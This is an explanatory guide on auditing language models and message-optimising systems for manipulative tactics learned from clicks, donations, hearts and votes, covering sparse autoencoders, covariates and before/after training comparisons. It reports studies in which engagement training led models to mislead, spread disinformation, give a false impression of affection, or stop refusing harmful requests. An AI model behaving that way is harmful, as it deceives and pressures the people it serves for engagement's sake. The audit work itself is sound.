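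The trouble is that a message's subject usually affects its embedding more than its tactic does. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none of which stands for the subject or the tactic alone, but an invented version with two numbers shows the problem:

| Reminder | Subject | Tactic | After subtracting the appeal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| School, plain request | 10 | 0 | 0, −1 |
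| School, "I told Maria you would help" | 10 | 2 | 0, 1 |
| Well, plain request | 0 | 0 | 0, −1 |
| Well, "I told Joseph you would help" | 0 | 2 | 0, 1 |

The two school reminders are 2 apart, while the two reminders that make a promise on the reader's behalf are 10 apart. If the auditor asks for two groups, k-means will put the school reminders in one and the well reminders in the other. Each group will contain one plain request and one promise, so the auditor will learn only that the charity raises money for schools and wells.

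*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with real texts. BERTopic, a popular clustering tool, produced 12 groups of restaurant reviews that helped to predict a reviewer's rating. Five were complaints about a type of food or order: sushi and fish, Chinese dishes, Italian dishes, pizza and breakfast. The researchers' own method found complaints about dishonest business practices and aggressive staff, which could occur in any restaurant.

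Only one of the 20 groups BERTopic found in Upworthy's headlines predicted which of two headlines would get more clicks. A likely reason is that both headlines promoted the same story, so a group based on subject would often contain both. The result suggests that topic clustering misses tactics but doesn't prove it, because the researchers were looking for anything that predicted clicks, not just tactics.

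### Taking the subject out

One remedy is to compare only messages about the same offer, as in the last column of the invented table. The auditor averages the embeddings of all the drafts for an appeal and subtracts that average from each draft's embedding. The two promises then have identical numbers, and so do the two plain requests, so k-means groups the reminders by tactic. This fails if every draft for an appeal uses the same tactic. For example, if all the clinic reminders use fear, subtracting the average removes the evidence of it.

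When drafts come in pairs, the auditor can cluster the differences between them. Subtracting the plain request from the promise gives (0, 2) for both the school and the well. Subtracting the other way round gives (0, −2), so a useful rule is always to subtract the draft the software rejected from the one it chose. Each group then shows something the software may have favoured.

If there is only one message for each appeal, the auditor can replace names, places and causes with neutral placeholders before embedding the messages. "She waited for your gift at the school in Kisumu" becomes "She waited for your gift at the PLACE in PLACE." Some subject matter will survive in the remaining words. Sometimes the subject is part of the tactic, as when a message mentions cancer to frighten people who have no particular reason to worry about it. Clustering the messages both with and without the replacements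 is therefore worthwhile.

Even after these corrections, clustering usually puts each message in one group, but a message can combine several tactics. An auditor needs a method that can record that the same reminder contains a promise, a deadline and a compliment.

### HypotheSAEs, step by step

Movva and colleagues designed HypotheSAEs to find features of texts that predict an outcome, such as clicks, without anyone listing the features beforehand. Its main component is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network. The encoder turns an embedding into a list of features, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the embedding from that list. The network is sparse because it can use only a few features for each text. In practice, this makes many of the features match a single recognisable idea, such as surprise.

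In symbols, for an embedding e:

z = ReLU(TopK(W₁(e − b₁) + b₂))

ê = W₂z + b₃

The first line is the encoder and the second is the decoder. TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any negative values to zero. Training adjusts the numbers in the matrices W and the lists b to minimise ‖e − ê‖², the squared distance between the original embedding e and the rebuilt embedding ê.

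The whole method has five steps:

1. An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers.
2. The sparse autoencoder learns features from these lists, without using any information about responses. For Upworthy's headlines, the researchers combined an autoencoder with 256 features, eight of them available to each headline, and one with 32 features, four of them available to each headline.
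3. A regression selects features that predict the response. It has a penalty that pushes the weights of weak features to zero, and the researchers adjust this penalty until exactly 20 features remain.
4. A language model compares ten texts in which a feature is strong with ten in which it is weak, and describes what distinguishes them. It does this three times for each feature. A second model tests the three descriptions on 200 texts, and the researchers keep the most accurate one.
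5. The second model labels a set of held-out texts, which played no part in the earlier steps, using only the descriptions. Another regression tests whether these labels predict the response.

The last step matters most to an auditor because it tests the sentence that will appear in the audit report. That sentence may fit the messages less well than the feature it describes does.

An auditor can look for tactics that the optimisation would reward by running the method with whether the recipient donated as the outcome. Running it again with whether the software chose or rejected a draft as the outcome lets the auditor look for tactics the software favoured. A tactic that appears in both sets of results deserves attention first.

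### The separation score and its bound

The *separation score* measures how strongly a description predicts the response. Let Y be the response, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let Ẑ be 1 if a text fits the description and 0 if it does not. The score is the gap between the two averages:

S(Ẑ) = |E[Y | Ẑ = 1] − E[Y | Ẑ = 0]|

The feature itself has a score S(Z), where Z is 1 if the feature is active in the text. Movva and colleagues prove that the two scores cannot differ by more than δ, a measure of how badly the description fits the feature:

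|S(Ẑ) − S(Z)| ≤ δ, where δ = (1 − min(recall, precision)) / min(Pr[Ẑ = 0], Pr[Z = 0])

Precision is the share of messages fitting the description that activate the feature, and recall is the share of messages activating the feature that fit the description.

Suppose a feature is active in 10% of the charity's drafts. Those drafts beat a rival draft 66% of the time and the others 48% of the time, so S(Z) is 0.18. A language model describes the feature as "says that someone has promised the reader's help", with a precision of 95% and a recall of 92%. Then δ is 0.08 / 0.90, or about 0.09, so the description's separation score is at least 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. If the recall were only 80%, δ would be 0.22, and the bound would no longer guarantee a positive score.

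The bound is much less useful for single donations. In the charity's random traffic, guilt raised the donation rate by only 0.6 percentage points, a separation score of 0.006. A description of such a feature would need precision and recall of about 99.5% each to guarantee that it predicts anything. Real descriptions are much less accurate. In a test on restaurant reviews, the researchers generated ten descriptions for each of 20 features and scored them on F1, which combines precision and recall. The best description of a typical feature scored 0.79.

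The bound still explains why accurate descriptions are worth the effort. In the same test, the most accurate descriptions together explained 76% of the variation in ratings, compared with 61% for the least accurate. For one feature, the best description, about disputes over bills or refunds, predicted ratings, while the worst, about managers responding to a complaint, barely predicted them.

### What the method found in headlines

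Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on Upworthy's headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. It produced 20 hypotheses for each dataset, and 45 of the 60 were statistically significant on held-out texts. The best of three rival methods produced 24 significant hypotheses. BERTopic produced 23, and prompting a language model to suggest explanations from examples produced 20.

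HypotheSAEs was also cheap and fast. At January 2025 prices, analysing about 114,000 speech extracts cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes. The rival method that produced 24 significant hypotheses cost about $70 and took 15 hours on 20,000 extracts.

For the headlines, the researchers compared the versions with the highest and lowest click rates in each test to find what distinguished the winner. The table gives some of the 15 significant results. A positive score means headlines with the feature tended to win.

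| Feature of the headline | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Mentions photographs or other images | +0.26 |
| Mentions something uncomfortable or embarrassing | +0.16 |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| Mentions a response to offensive behaviour | +0.09 |
| Asks the reader a question directly | −0.12 |
| Mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| Mentions actions that help a community | −0.16 |

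These are more specific than the finding that negative words attract clicks, and they show that a feature can predict responses without being exploitative. Mentioning a photograph is harmless, and a headline about someone's embarrassing experience does not shame its reader. The auditor has to read the headlines in each group and judge whether they gain clicks through pressure, fear or deception.

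The scores probably exaggerate how much these features matter in an ordinary test, because the researchers left out headlines with middling click rates. The 20 hypotheses also explain only part of what made a headline win. Together they had an AUC of 0.69, which means they would rank a random winner above a random loser 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the loss came at the autoencoder stage. Predictions from the autoencoder's features had an AUC 0.08 lower than predictions from the original embeddings, possibly because there were too few headlines to learn more features. A rare tactic could be lost at this stage, before a language model could describe it.

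### Comparing two responses to the same request

When people choose between two texts, the differences between the texts may show why one was preferred. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the votes developers use to train chatbots. Each vote compares two responses to the same request. The researchers subtract one response's embedding from the other's and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value can be positive or negative, depending on which response contains more of that feature.

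A language model then describes each feature, and a second one checks the description on 300 other pairs. Finally, a regression estimates how the feature affects a response's chance of winning. It accounts for length, since people often prefer longer responses.

On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the method found that refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. A codebook of persuasive tactics would be unlikely to include "does not refuse". The researchers read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found chatbots correctly refusing harmful requests while their rivals often complied. In another dataset, HH-RLHF, people preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests. Training a chatbot with a reward model based on LMArena's votes could therefore make it stop refusing, although nobody had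 set that as a goal.

An auditor could use the method on Kuaishou's notifications with little change, because the company already records which of two notifications for the same video gets more clicks. The method would also work for the charity's drafts.

Comparing two drafts cannot detect anything they share. If every draft tells supporters that Maria is expecting their help, the comparison will not reveal this tactic. *What's In My Human Feedback?* separates "measurable" preferences, the features that vary within pairs, from "expressed" preferences, the features that predict the votes. The auditor should list the measurable ones first, because a tactic missing from that list may be absent from the drafts or present in all of them.

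The features also did not capture some influences on the votes. Across seven datasets, predicting votes from the features improved on guessing by about two-thirds as much as using a reward model did.

The approaches therefore work best together:

| Approach | What it can find | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | Small average effects of words chosen in advance | Tactics expressed in ordinary words |
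| Topic clustering | Subjects that attract responses | Tactics used across many subjects |
| HypotheSAEs | Unexpected features that predict a response | Rare features and those the embeddings barely register |
| Autoencoder on paired differences | What distinguishes a winning text from its rival | Anything both texts share |

None of them replaces the campaign facts, because "Your gift will be doubled until midnight" has the same embedding whether or not the offer ends tonight.

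### When the audience explains the pattern

Removing the subject does not remove differences between audiences. If the charity's software sends the line about Maria mostly to loyal donors, the line will predict donations even if it has no effect. Statisticians call a fact such as donor loyalty a *covariate*.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, adapt HypotheSAEs to deal with this. They cite the finding that mentions of national parks help predict a US politician's party. National parks are not an especially partisan issue, but states differ widely in how much public land they have, and they also differ in which party is stronger.

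The researchers change only the step that selects features, in two ways. *Demeaning with reweighting* subtracts each group's average from the features and the outcome, then gives small groups as much weight as large ones. At the charity, this would compare loyal donors only with each other and keep the largest group's data from masking a tactic used on a small one. *Interaction terms* let a feature have a different effect in each group. They can reveal a line that raises donations from people who have stopped giving but lowers them among current donors, even if the two effects cancel out.

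To test both methods, Xu and colleagues planted known differences in summaries of congressional bills and scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each method's descriptions matched them. When the relevant texts were rarest, demeaning with reweighting scored 0.73, compared with 0.39 for the standard method. When the effect reversed between two periods, interaction terms scored 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the standard method. Neither adaptation beat the standard method on the test designed for the other, so an auditor who does not know which problem to expect should try both.

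The researchers also looked for what distinguishes teachers who are good at correcting pupils' mistakes in mathematics. The standard method picked out language that enforces discipline. After the researchers accounted for behaviour management, the new method, demeaning with reweighting, picked out teachers who asked pupils to explain ideas to one another. Experts rated the hypotheses found only by the new method as more helpful, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 2.5. The evidence is weak because it covers only five hypotheses from each method across two datasets, with two experts for each dataset.

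Both adaptations depend on someone choosing the right covariates, and neither can account for a covariate the charity never recorded. Even with good covariates, the result is only a correlation, so the auditor has to add or remove the suspected tactic to test whether it causes the response.

### Chance findings and unstable features

The autoencoders for Upworthy's headlines had 288 features in total. If none was related to clicks and an auditor tested each at the usual 5% level, about 14 would appear significant by chance. Movva and colleagues reduce this risk by choosing 20 features on one set of headlines and testing their descriptions on another. They also divide the 5% threshold by 20, so each description must be significant at the 0.25% level.

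The held-out messages must be new. Upworthy sometimes used the same headline in several tests, so the researchers made sure no headline appeared in both sets. An auditor of the charity should hold out whole appeals, because drafts for the same appeal may share most of their sentences. Robertson and colleagues took a stricter approach, developing their analysis on a small part of the archive and receiving the main data only after reviewers had accepted their plan.

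A looser standard may suit an auditor who wants a list of candidates to investigate. The method in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) limits the expected share of false discoveries among the features it keeps. It makes an artificial copy of each feature that preserves the feature's correlations with other features but has no link of its own to the outcome. It keeps a feature only if that feature predicts the outcome better than its copy by a sufficient margin. In a test on film reviews with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, it kept 129 of 512 features, of which at most about 13 would be expected to be false.

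The test used one small language model and one random seed, and the guarantee depends on a simplified statistical model of the features. The paper describes the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, but some could be real tactics that failed the test because their effect was weak or they overlapped with a stronger feature. An auditor should not clear a tactic just because a method like this left it out.

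Retraining the autoencoder can also change the features, because training starts from random numbers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* compares two runs on the same data and shows five pairs of similar descriptions, but does not report how many of the 32 features recurred. Some pairs match only loosely. One run found responses that question the user's motives, and the closest feature in the other run was responses that ask questions or express confusion. To someone looking for manipulation, questioning a person's motives is quite different from being confused.

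The auditor also chooses the number of features. On one dataset, a 32-feature autoencoder found 24 distinct features with reliable descriptions, while a 128-feature version found 72. It is therefore better to train the autoencoder several times at different sizes, match features that are strong in the same messages, and report how often each suspected tactic recurs. An auditor shouldn't report the number of features from one run as the number of tactics a company uses.

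### Descriptions that flatter the data

A language model can nearly always find something that ten messages have in common, even when the feature has no clear meaning. Its description then makes the group look more coherent than it is. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, an average of 19.6 of the 32 features had descriptions that passed the reliability check. Without that check, an auditor would also have had about 12 plausible but unreliable descriptions.

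The examples shown to the model also affect how broadly it describes a feature. When Movva and colleagues used only the strongest examples from a set of Wikipedia articles, a feature about European leaders could be described as "articles about Napoleon". At the charity, a feature might cover every message that makes a commitment on the reader's behalf, but its ten strongest examples might all mention Maria. The auditor would then search for messages about Maria and miss those that use the same tactic with Joseph.

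A description can also be accurate but too favourable. A model might summarise "I told Maria you would help" and similar lines as "creates a personal connection with the beneficiary", which fits the messages but leaves out the pressure. The auditor should read strong, moderate and weak examples and write a separate description before seeing the model's, then compare the two.

Even an accurate description of a group of messages can suggest the wrong explanation for its results. In one of the feedback datasets, responses that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, so these responses may have lost because they were off topic. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the voters placed themselves in the political centre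 or on the left.

### When the experiment was not random

Even a careful analysis can go wrong if the company's experiments were faulty. *Matias (2024)*, a research update by one of the Upworthy archive's creators, reports that a scientist noticed uneven numbers of views for headlines that should have had equal chances. The problem affected tests from 25 June 2013 to 10 January 2014, about 22% of the total.

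The archive's creators interviewed engineers, read the code that assigned headlines and ran simulations before publishing the data. Their best explanation is a fault outside that code, in another company's service that stored copies of Upworthy's pages during busy periods. The service may have stored a page with one headline and shown it to everyone until the copy expired, then done the same with the next. If so, the headlines reached people at different times of day, and a headline shown during a busy evening might have done well because of the audience at that hour.

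Several research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and their findings held. Robertson and colleagues got nearly identical results, and HypotheSAEs had excluded the affected period from the start. Matias points out that removing a few thousand experiments is unlikely to overturn results based on more than 25,000. An audit of a single company may have only a few dozen experiments, so one fault could change its conclusion. The auditor should therefore check whether the drafts went out at the same times, as well as whether each reached about the expected number of people.

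### Adding the discovery to the codebook

Once the auditor has found a suspicious group, an autoencoder is no longer the best tool for counting its messages. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, and that simpler methods often detect known ones better. They cite a comparison on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers did no better with autoencoder features than with a language model's original internal numbers. In another comparison, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an autoencoder.

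The auditor should therefore write an ordinary codebook entry for the group. For the charity, the new tactic might be called "presumed promise" and defined as saying or implying that the reader has agreed to help, or that someone has agreed on the reader's behalf, when the reader has not. "I told Maria you would help" counts. "I told Maria I would ask you" is a near miss, because the reader can refuse without breaking anyone's promise. "You pledged €20 in March" is also a near miss if the reader did make the pledge.

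After the usual trial on fresh messages, the labellers apply the new codebook to all the messages. Their labels then replace the autoencoder's feature, so its mistakes no longer affect the count. If presumed promises make up 5% of the drafts but 20% of the reminders sent, the amplification ratio is 4. Labellers using the first codebook would have recorded this tactic as absent.

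## Comparing a language model before and after training on audience response

The amplification ratio becomes unreliable once an organisation trains its language model on responses, because the training changes the drafts as well as the choice between them. Suppose the invented charity does this, and presumed promises come to make up 20% of both its drafts and the reminders it sends. Their ratio would fall from 4 to 1, although supporters would receive as many of them as before. The auditor therefore needs to know what the model would have written without that training.

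### The basic design

Developers usually train a model towards several goals at once and give each goal a weight. If the charity's goals were accuracy, politeness and donations, a higher weight on donations would push the model harder towards whatever wording raises money. The auditor can ask for versions that differ only in this weight and compare them:

1. The charity's engineers train three versions on the same data for the same number of steps, with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on donations.
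2. Each version writes one reminder for each of 2,000 briefs that played no part in the training. A brief describes an appeal and gives the facts.
3. Labellers apply the codebook to all 6,000 reminders in random order, without knowing which version wrote which.
4. The auditor calculates how often each version used each tactic.

The invented results might look like this:

| Reminders that... | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
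|---|---|---|---|
| use guilt | 6% | 11% | 19% |
| use false urgency | 9% | 9% | 8% |
| thank the supporter | 40% | 33% | 24% |

Training on donations probably caused the increase in guilt, because the 95% interval for the first increase is 3.3 to 6.7 percentage points and guilt rises again at the higher weight. False urgency is also a problem, but it did not grow, so the charity should look for its cause elsewhere, perhaps in the briefs or the original model. Thanks are worth counting because training can also make messages worse by removing something.

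As with autoencoders, two training runs with identical settings produce slightly different models. If the engineers train the weight-0 version twice, the auditor can see how much each tactic varies by chance. Using three weights also helps, since chance is less likely to produce a rise at both steps. A tactic's use doesn't have to rise in proportion to the weight, and it can jump at the lowest nonzero weight and then stay level.

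### Which model counts as "before"

The best "before" model is one that has had all the same training except the training on audience response, like the charity's weight-0 version. If the auditor uses the developers' starting model instead, a difference could come from the training on audience response or from anything else the developers did.

Other training can change a model's style considerably. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compares two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and finds that the original uses 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the version Meta trained to follow instructions uses none. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 uses 10.62, but it started from a different model and may always have used more dashes, so only the two Llama versions give a before-and-after comparison.

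Comparing a model with human writers leaves the cause even less certain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that chatbots overuse a figure of speech in which a writer corrects a phrase for emphasis, probably because of training on people's ratings. The paper acknowledges that its measurements can't confirm this cause, because they compare trained models with people, not with the same models before that training. An audit that compared the charity's reminders with those of human fundraisers would have the same limitation.

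### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Meta has published a comparison that closely follows the basic design. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press on a reply and add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* partly because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week.

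Hearts are rare, at about one per 1,000 replies, so the researchers built a dataset of a million replies in which 10% had hearts. They used it to train a reward model that predicts whether a reply will get a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The company assigned users to the three versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

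| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that earned a heart | 0.100% | 0.110% | 0.128% |
| Relative increase | | 9.7% | 28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Follow-up questions | | about half as many | about half as many |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies. The writing changed more. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, although their average length changed by no more than 2%. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish.

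Saying "bye" matters here because nobody at Meta asked for it and it became more common at each step, though the codebook does not class it as an exploitative tactic. Auditors should also examine other lines that the reward model scored highly. One ended "Take care of yourself and know you're loved," which could give a lonely user a false belief about what a chatbot feels. The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so an auditor should compare the versions separately for each type of conversation.

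An auditor could have flagged goodbyes as a risk before Meta trained the model. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were already twice as likely as the average reply to earn a heart, because users often give one as they leave. A search for features that predict a reward, like the one Movva and colleagues ran on headlines, might have put "bye" on a list of things to watch. But it could not have shown that training would make these replies almost four times as common.

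Han and colleagues found the changes by reading examples and using a sentiment classifier, which scores how positive a text is. They acknowledge that this method is "not scalable" and lacks the nuance to detect finer changes. It works for a word as conspicuous as "bye", but a reader could easily miss a slight increase in pressure across thousands of replies.

An autoencoder trained on the differences between the weight-0 and weight-0.3 replies to the same prompts could pick up changes nobody thought to look for. Labellers can then count anything suspicious in each of the three versions.

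### What fixed prompts leave out

Live tests cannot replace a fixed set of prompts, because users adapt to the model they are talking to. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a model can improve its score by leading users to send prompts it handles well, without answering any given prompt better. For instance, a chatbot that says goodbye early may avoid the difficult questions that come later. Giving every version the same prompts removes this effect.

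Comparing replies to single prompts also misses tactics that take several turns. A chatbot might encourage someone to confide in it on Monday and mention their loneliness on Friday when they try to leave. The auditor can catch some of this by including recorded conversations of different lengths and asking each version for the next reply. But the user in the recording was reacting to a different model, so the auditor should also read complete conversations from live use. An average over all prompts can also hide manipulation aimed at a minority of users, so the auditor should test for that separately. A charity's reminders to supporters are simpler to compare, because the charity writes the briefs for them and the supporters don't.

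### Training an advert writer on clicks

Meta's language model AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* explains how Meta used clicks to create a reward for training it. Advertisers had long tested several handwritten texts for the same advert, leaving the image and target audience unchanged. Meta made about seven million pairs from texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times, and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as the better one.

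A reward model trained on these pairs picked the better text about 57% of the time on new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The developers then trained the language model to maximise

r(x, y) − β × KL − α × length(y)

Here x is the advertiser's text, y is the model's version and r is the reward model's score. KL measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point, and the weights β and α set the penalties for drift and length.

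The reward model's score kept rising during training, but the adverts eventually became irrelevant or repetitive. Meta therefore chose a version from before that point, using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data. These checks can catch text that has obviously got worse, but they might miss a fluent advert that frightens people, particularly if the second reward model had also learned that fear attracts clicks.

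In early 2024, Meta ran a ten-week test in which it randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the model AdLlama was trained from. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% interval for that increase runs from about 0.7% to 13%, so the true gain could be very small or about twice the estimate. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ad text.

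Neither the paper nor its supplement examines which appeals AdLlama learned. The extra clicks might have come from clearer offers, stronger deadlines or more alarming claims. Meta could find out fairly easily because it has the models from before and after training. An auditor would give both models the same few thousand adverts and label the appeals in the results.

In this comparison, the auditor should label both the model's suggestions and the adverts that people eventually saw, because advertisers decide which suggestions to use. If alarming text were common among the suggestions but rare among the published adverts, advertisers would be filtering it out. The auditor should also include Llama 2 Chat, the model that Meta started from. Before training it on clicks, Meta had taught it to imitate rewritten adverts, and the instructions for those rewrites included "empathize" and "focus selling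 point", so an emotional appeal could have entered at that stage.

The same is true of a system that writes product titles for Alibaba's shopping platform. In *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to imitate successful titles, some of them chosen for high click rates. They then trained it on the results of live tests. Its titles had a click rate 0.46% below that of human titles before this second training and 1.11% above it afterwards. An auditor would need a version from each stage, because a tactic in the successful titles would already be present in the model before it was trained on the live tests.

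Smaller teams can train on audience response too. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) describes a prototype that learns to write social media posts from engagement on Bluesky. It rewards a new post for resembling a successful earlier one. If the earlier post succeeded by making people angry, the prototype would reward the model for writing a similar one.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and social media users

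El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, looked for the kind of harm that Meta's advert study left unexamined. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated audiences:

1. A model reads a product description, a political candidate's biography or a news article, then writes two versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or social media post. Its instructions tell it to stay faithful to the source.
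2. Twenty simulated people comment on the two versions and choose one. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, plays each person from a short description.
3. The writing model trains on the versions that most of the audience chose. A second method also trains it to predict their comments.
4. The trained and untrained models write messages for 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A third model, GPT-4o, checks each message for harmful behaviour.

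The table shows how often GPT-4o found each behaviour, with the relative change in brackets.

| Behaviour | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% (+57.1%) | 1.27% (+39.6%) |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% (+5.7%) | 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% (+12.5%) | 29.87% (+11.9%) |
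| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% (+6.2%) | 24.97% (+8.5%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% (+22.3%) | 7.23% (+26.8%) |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% (+26.2%) | 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% (+139.2%) | 4.79% (+188.6%) |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% (−14.7%) | 5.53% (−28.9%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% (+5.6%) | 1.86% (+16.3%) |
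| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% (+26.5%) | 1.37% (+39.8%) |

The relative changes make small numbers look dramatic. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by 57.1%, but that is an increase from about nine sales pitches in 1,024 to about 15, which could easily be chance. The 188.6% rise in its social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to about 49, is much harder to attribute to chance.

The paper's abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, though the two figures come from different experiments. The sales figure comes from Llama trained on choices alone, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, and the deception figure comes from Llama trained on comments as well. The "increase in sales" means that simulated shoppers preferred the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, when 50% would be a tie.

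Llama's social media posts are the exception to the general pattern. Disinformation in them fell under both training methods, although the audience preferred the trained versions. An auditor therefore can't assume that training for engagement makes every model less accurate.

### How far to trust the simulation

A simulated audience is inexpensive and harms nobody, but its preferences may not match those of real people. El and Zou's published examples of simulated people include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. To check that their results did not depend on such characters, they repeated everything with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city.

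Populism and misrepresentation again rose, by averages of 19.3% and 18.0% respectively. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by 5.7%. El and Zou conclude that the increases in populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other effects depend more on the audience.

The repeat also roughly shows how much the figures vary by chance. Untrained Llama had no contact with either audience, yet its rate of social media disinformation was 7.78% in the first experiment and 5.86% in the second. That difference of 1.9 percentage points is nearly as large as the biggest fall after training, 2.25 points, so the fall may be due to chance. Qwen's rate after training with comments was 4.79% both times. The relative increase was 188.6% in one experiment and 77.4% in the other only because the untrained model's rate differed.

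An auditor can measure this kind of variation by having the untrained model write two full sets of messages and comparing them. Chen and colleagues similarly ran each live test at Alibaba in two identical groups and halved the weight of any result that did not occur in both.

El and Zou showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to 38 real people, who chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). These choices are weaker evidence than 925 independent ones would be, because each person made about 24 of them and there were only 49 pairs. The test also covered only sales, and it measured what people preferred, not whether the descriptions misled them. El and Zou note that shoppers who can look up a product or return it might punish false claims.

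The model that judged the messages also made mistakes. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 examples for four of the behaviours and on 16 of 20 for encouraging unsafe acts, where it missed four of the ten true cases. Because harmful messages were rare, an auditor could have people read every message the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest.

The judge's instructions are a bigger concern, because they define some behaviours very narrowly. A message counts as disinformation if it contains a number that is not in the source. In one example, the trained model reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78. The check would miss a false claim that contained no number. None of the five behaviours is an appeal to guilt, shame or fear, so a model could pass every check and still have learned to use all three. An auditor who repeats the experiment should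 use the codebook instead of the judge's instructions.

### Deployed systems in 2026

Evidence from a working advert system is consistent with the simulations. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese search company Baidu trains a model to write search adverts that lead to *conversions*, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. Before settling on a design, they added one reward at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps. The quality score in the table covers correctness, relevance and avoidance of risky content such as misleading claims.

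| Rewards used in training | Predicted conversion rate | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.881 |
| The same, plus conversions | 0.450% | 0.658 |
| The same, plus variety of wording | 0.320% | 0.621 |
| The same, plus quality | 0.184% | 0.935 |

Adding the reward for conversions more than tripled the predicted conversion rate and sharply lowered quality. A direct reward for quality restored quality but removed most of the predicted gain in conversions. The quality score combines three things, so the fall could mean more false claims or just more irrelevant text. These conversion rates are a model's predictions, but in live use the final system's conversion rate was 9.19% higher than that of Baidu's older model. In addition, 94% of its adverts passed the company's compliance checks, compared with 73% before.

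Meta has gone furthest in training repeatedly on its users' behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions it released publicly did so in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% on a measure of breadth and 19.4% on a measure of depth.

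The main reward came from trained annotators' preferences, but the developers also selected some training examples using predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. A goodbye can earn a heart, but it also gives the user a reason to stop, so a model trained on continued conversation might learn to avoid goodbyes or make leaving feel rude.

Nie and colleagues designed each round of training as a small step, so that the gains would add up over time. Tactics can add up the same way. If one became 10% more common with each new version, comparing consecutive versions might not reveal the increase, but after 14 updates the tactic would be 3.8 times as common as at the start. The auditor should therefore compare each new version with both the previous one and the first, using the same prompts every time. This is possible only if the company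 has kept the first version.

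## Testing messages with the tactic added or removed

In the invented charity's random traffic, 4.6% of guilt reminders and 4.0% of the others brought in a donation. Recipients got one kind or the other at random, but guilt may not be the reason for the gap, because the three guilt templates may also be shorter, better written or about a more popular appeal. To find out whether guilt itself brings in donations, the auditor has to remove it from a message, keep everything else the same and see how the response changes.

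### Why random sending is not enough

Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* gives a made-up example about political adverts. Negativity itself lowers turnout by 8 percentage points on average. But discussing policy raises turnout, and only a quarter of the negative adverts discuss it, compared with two-thirds of the others. A simple comparison of the two kinds of advert therefore shows turnout 10.7 points lower for the negative ones, even though people received the adverts at random.

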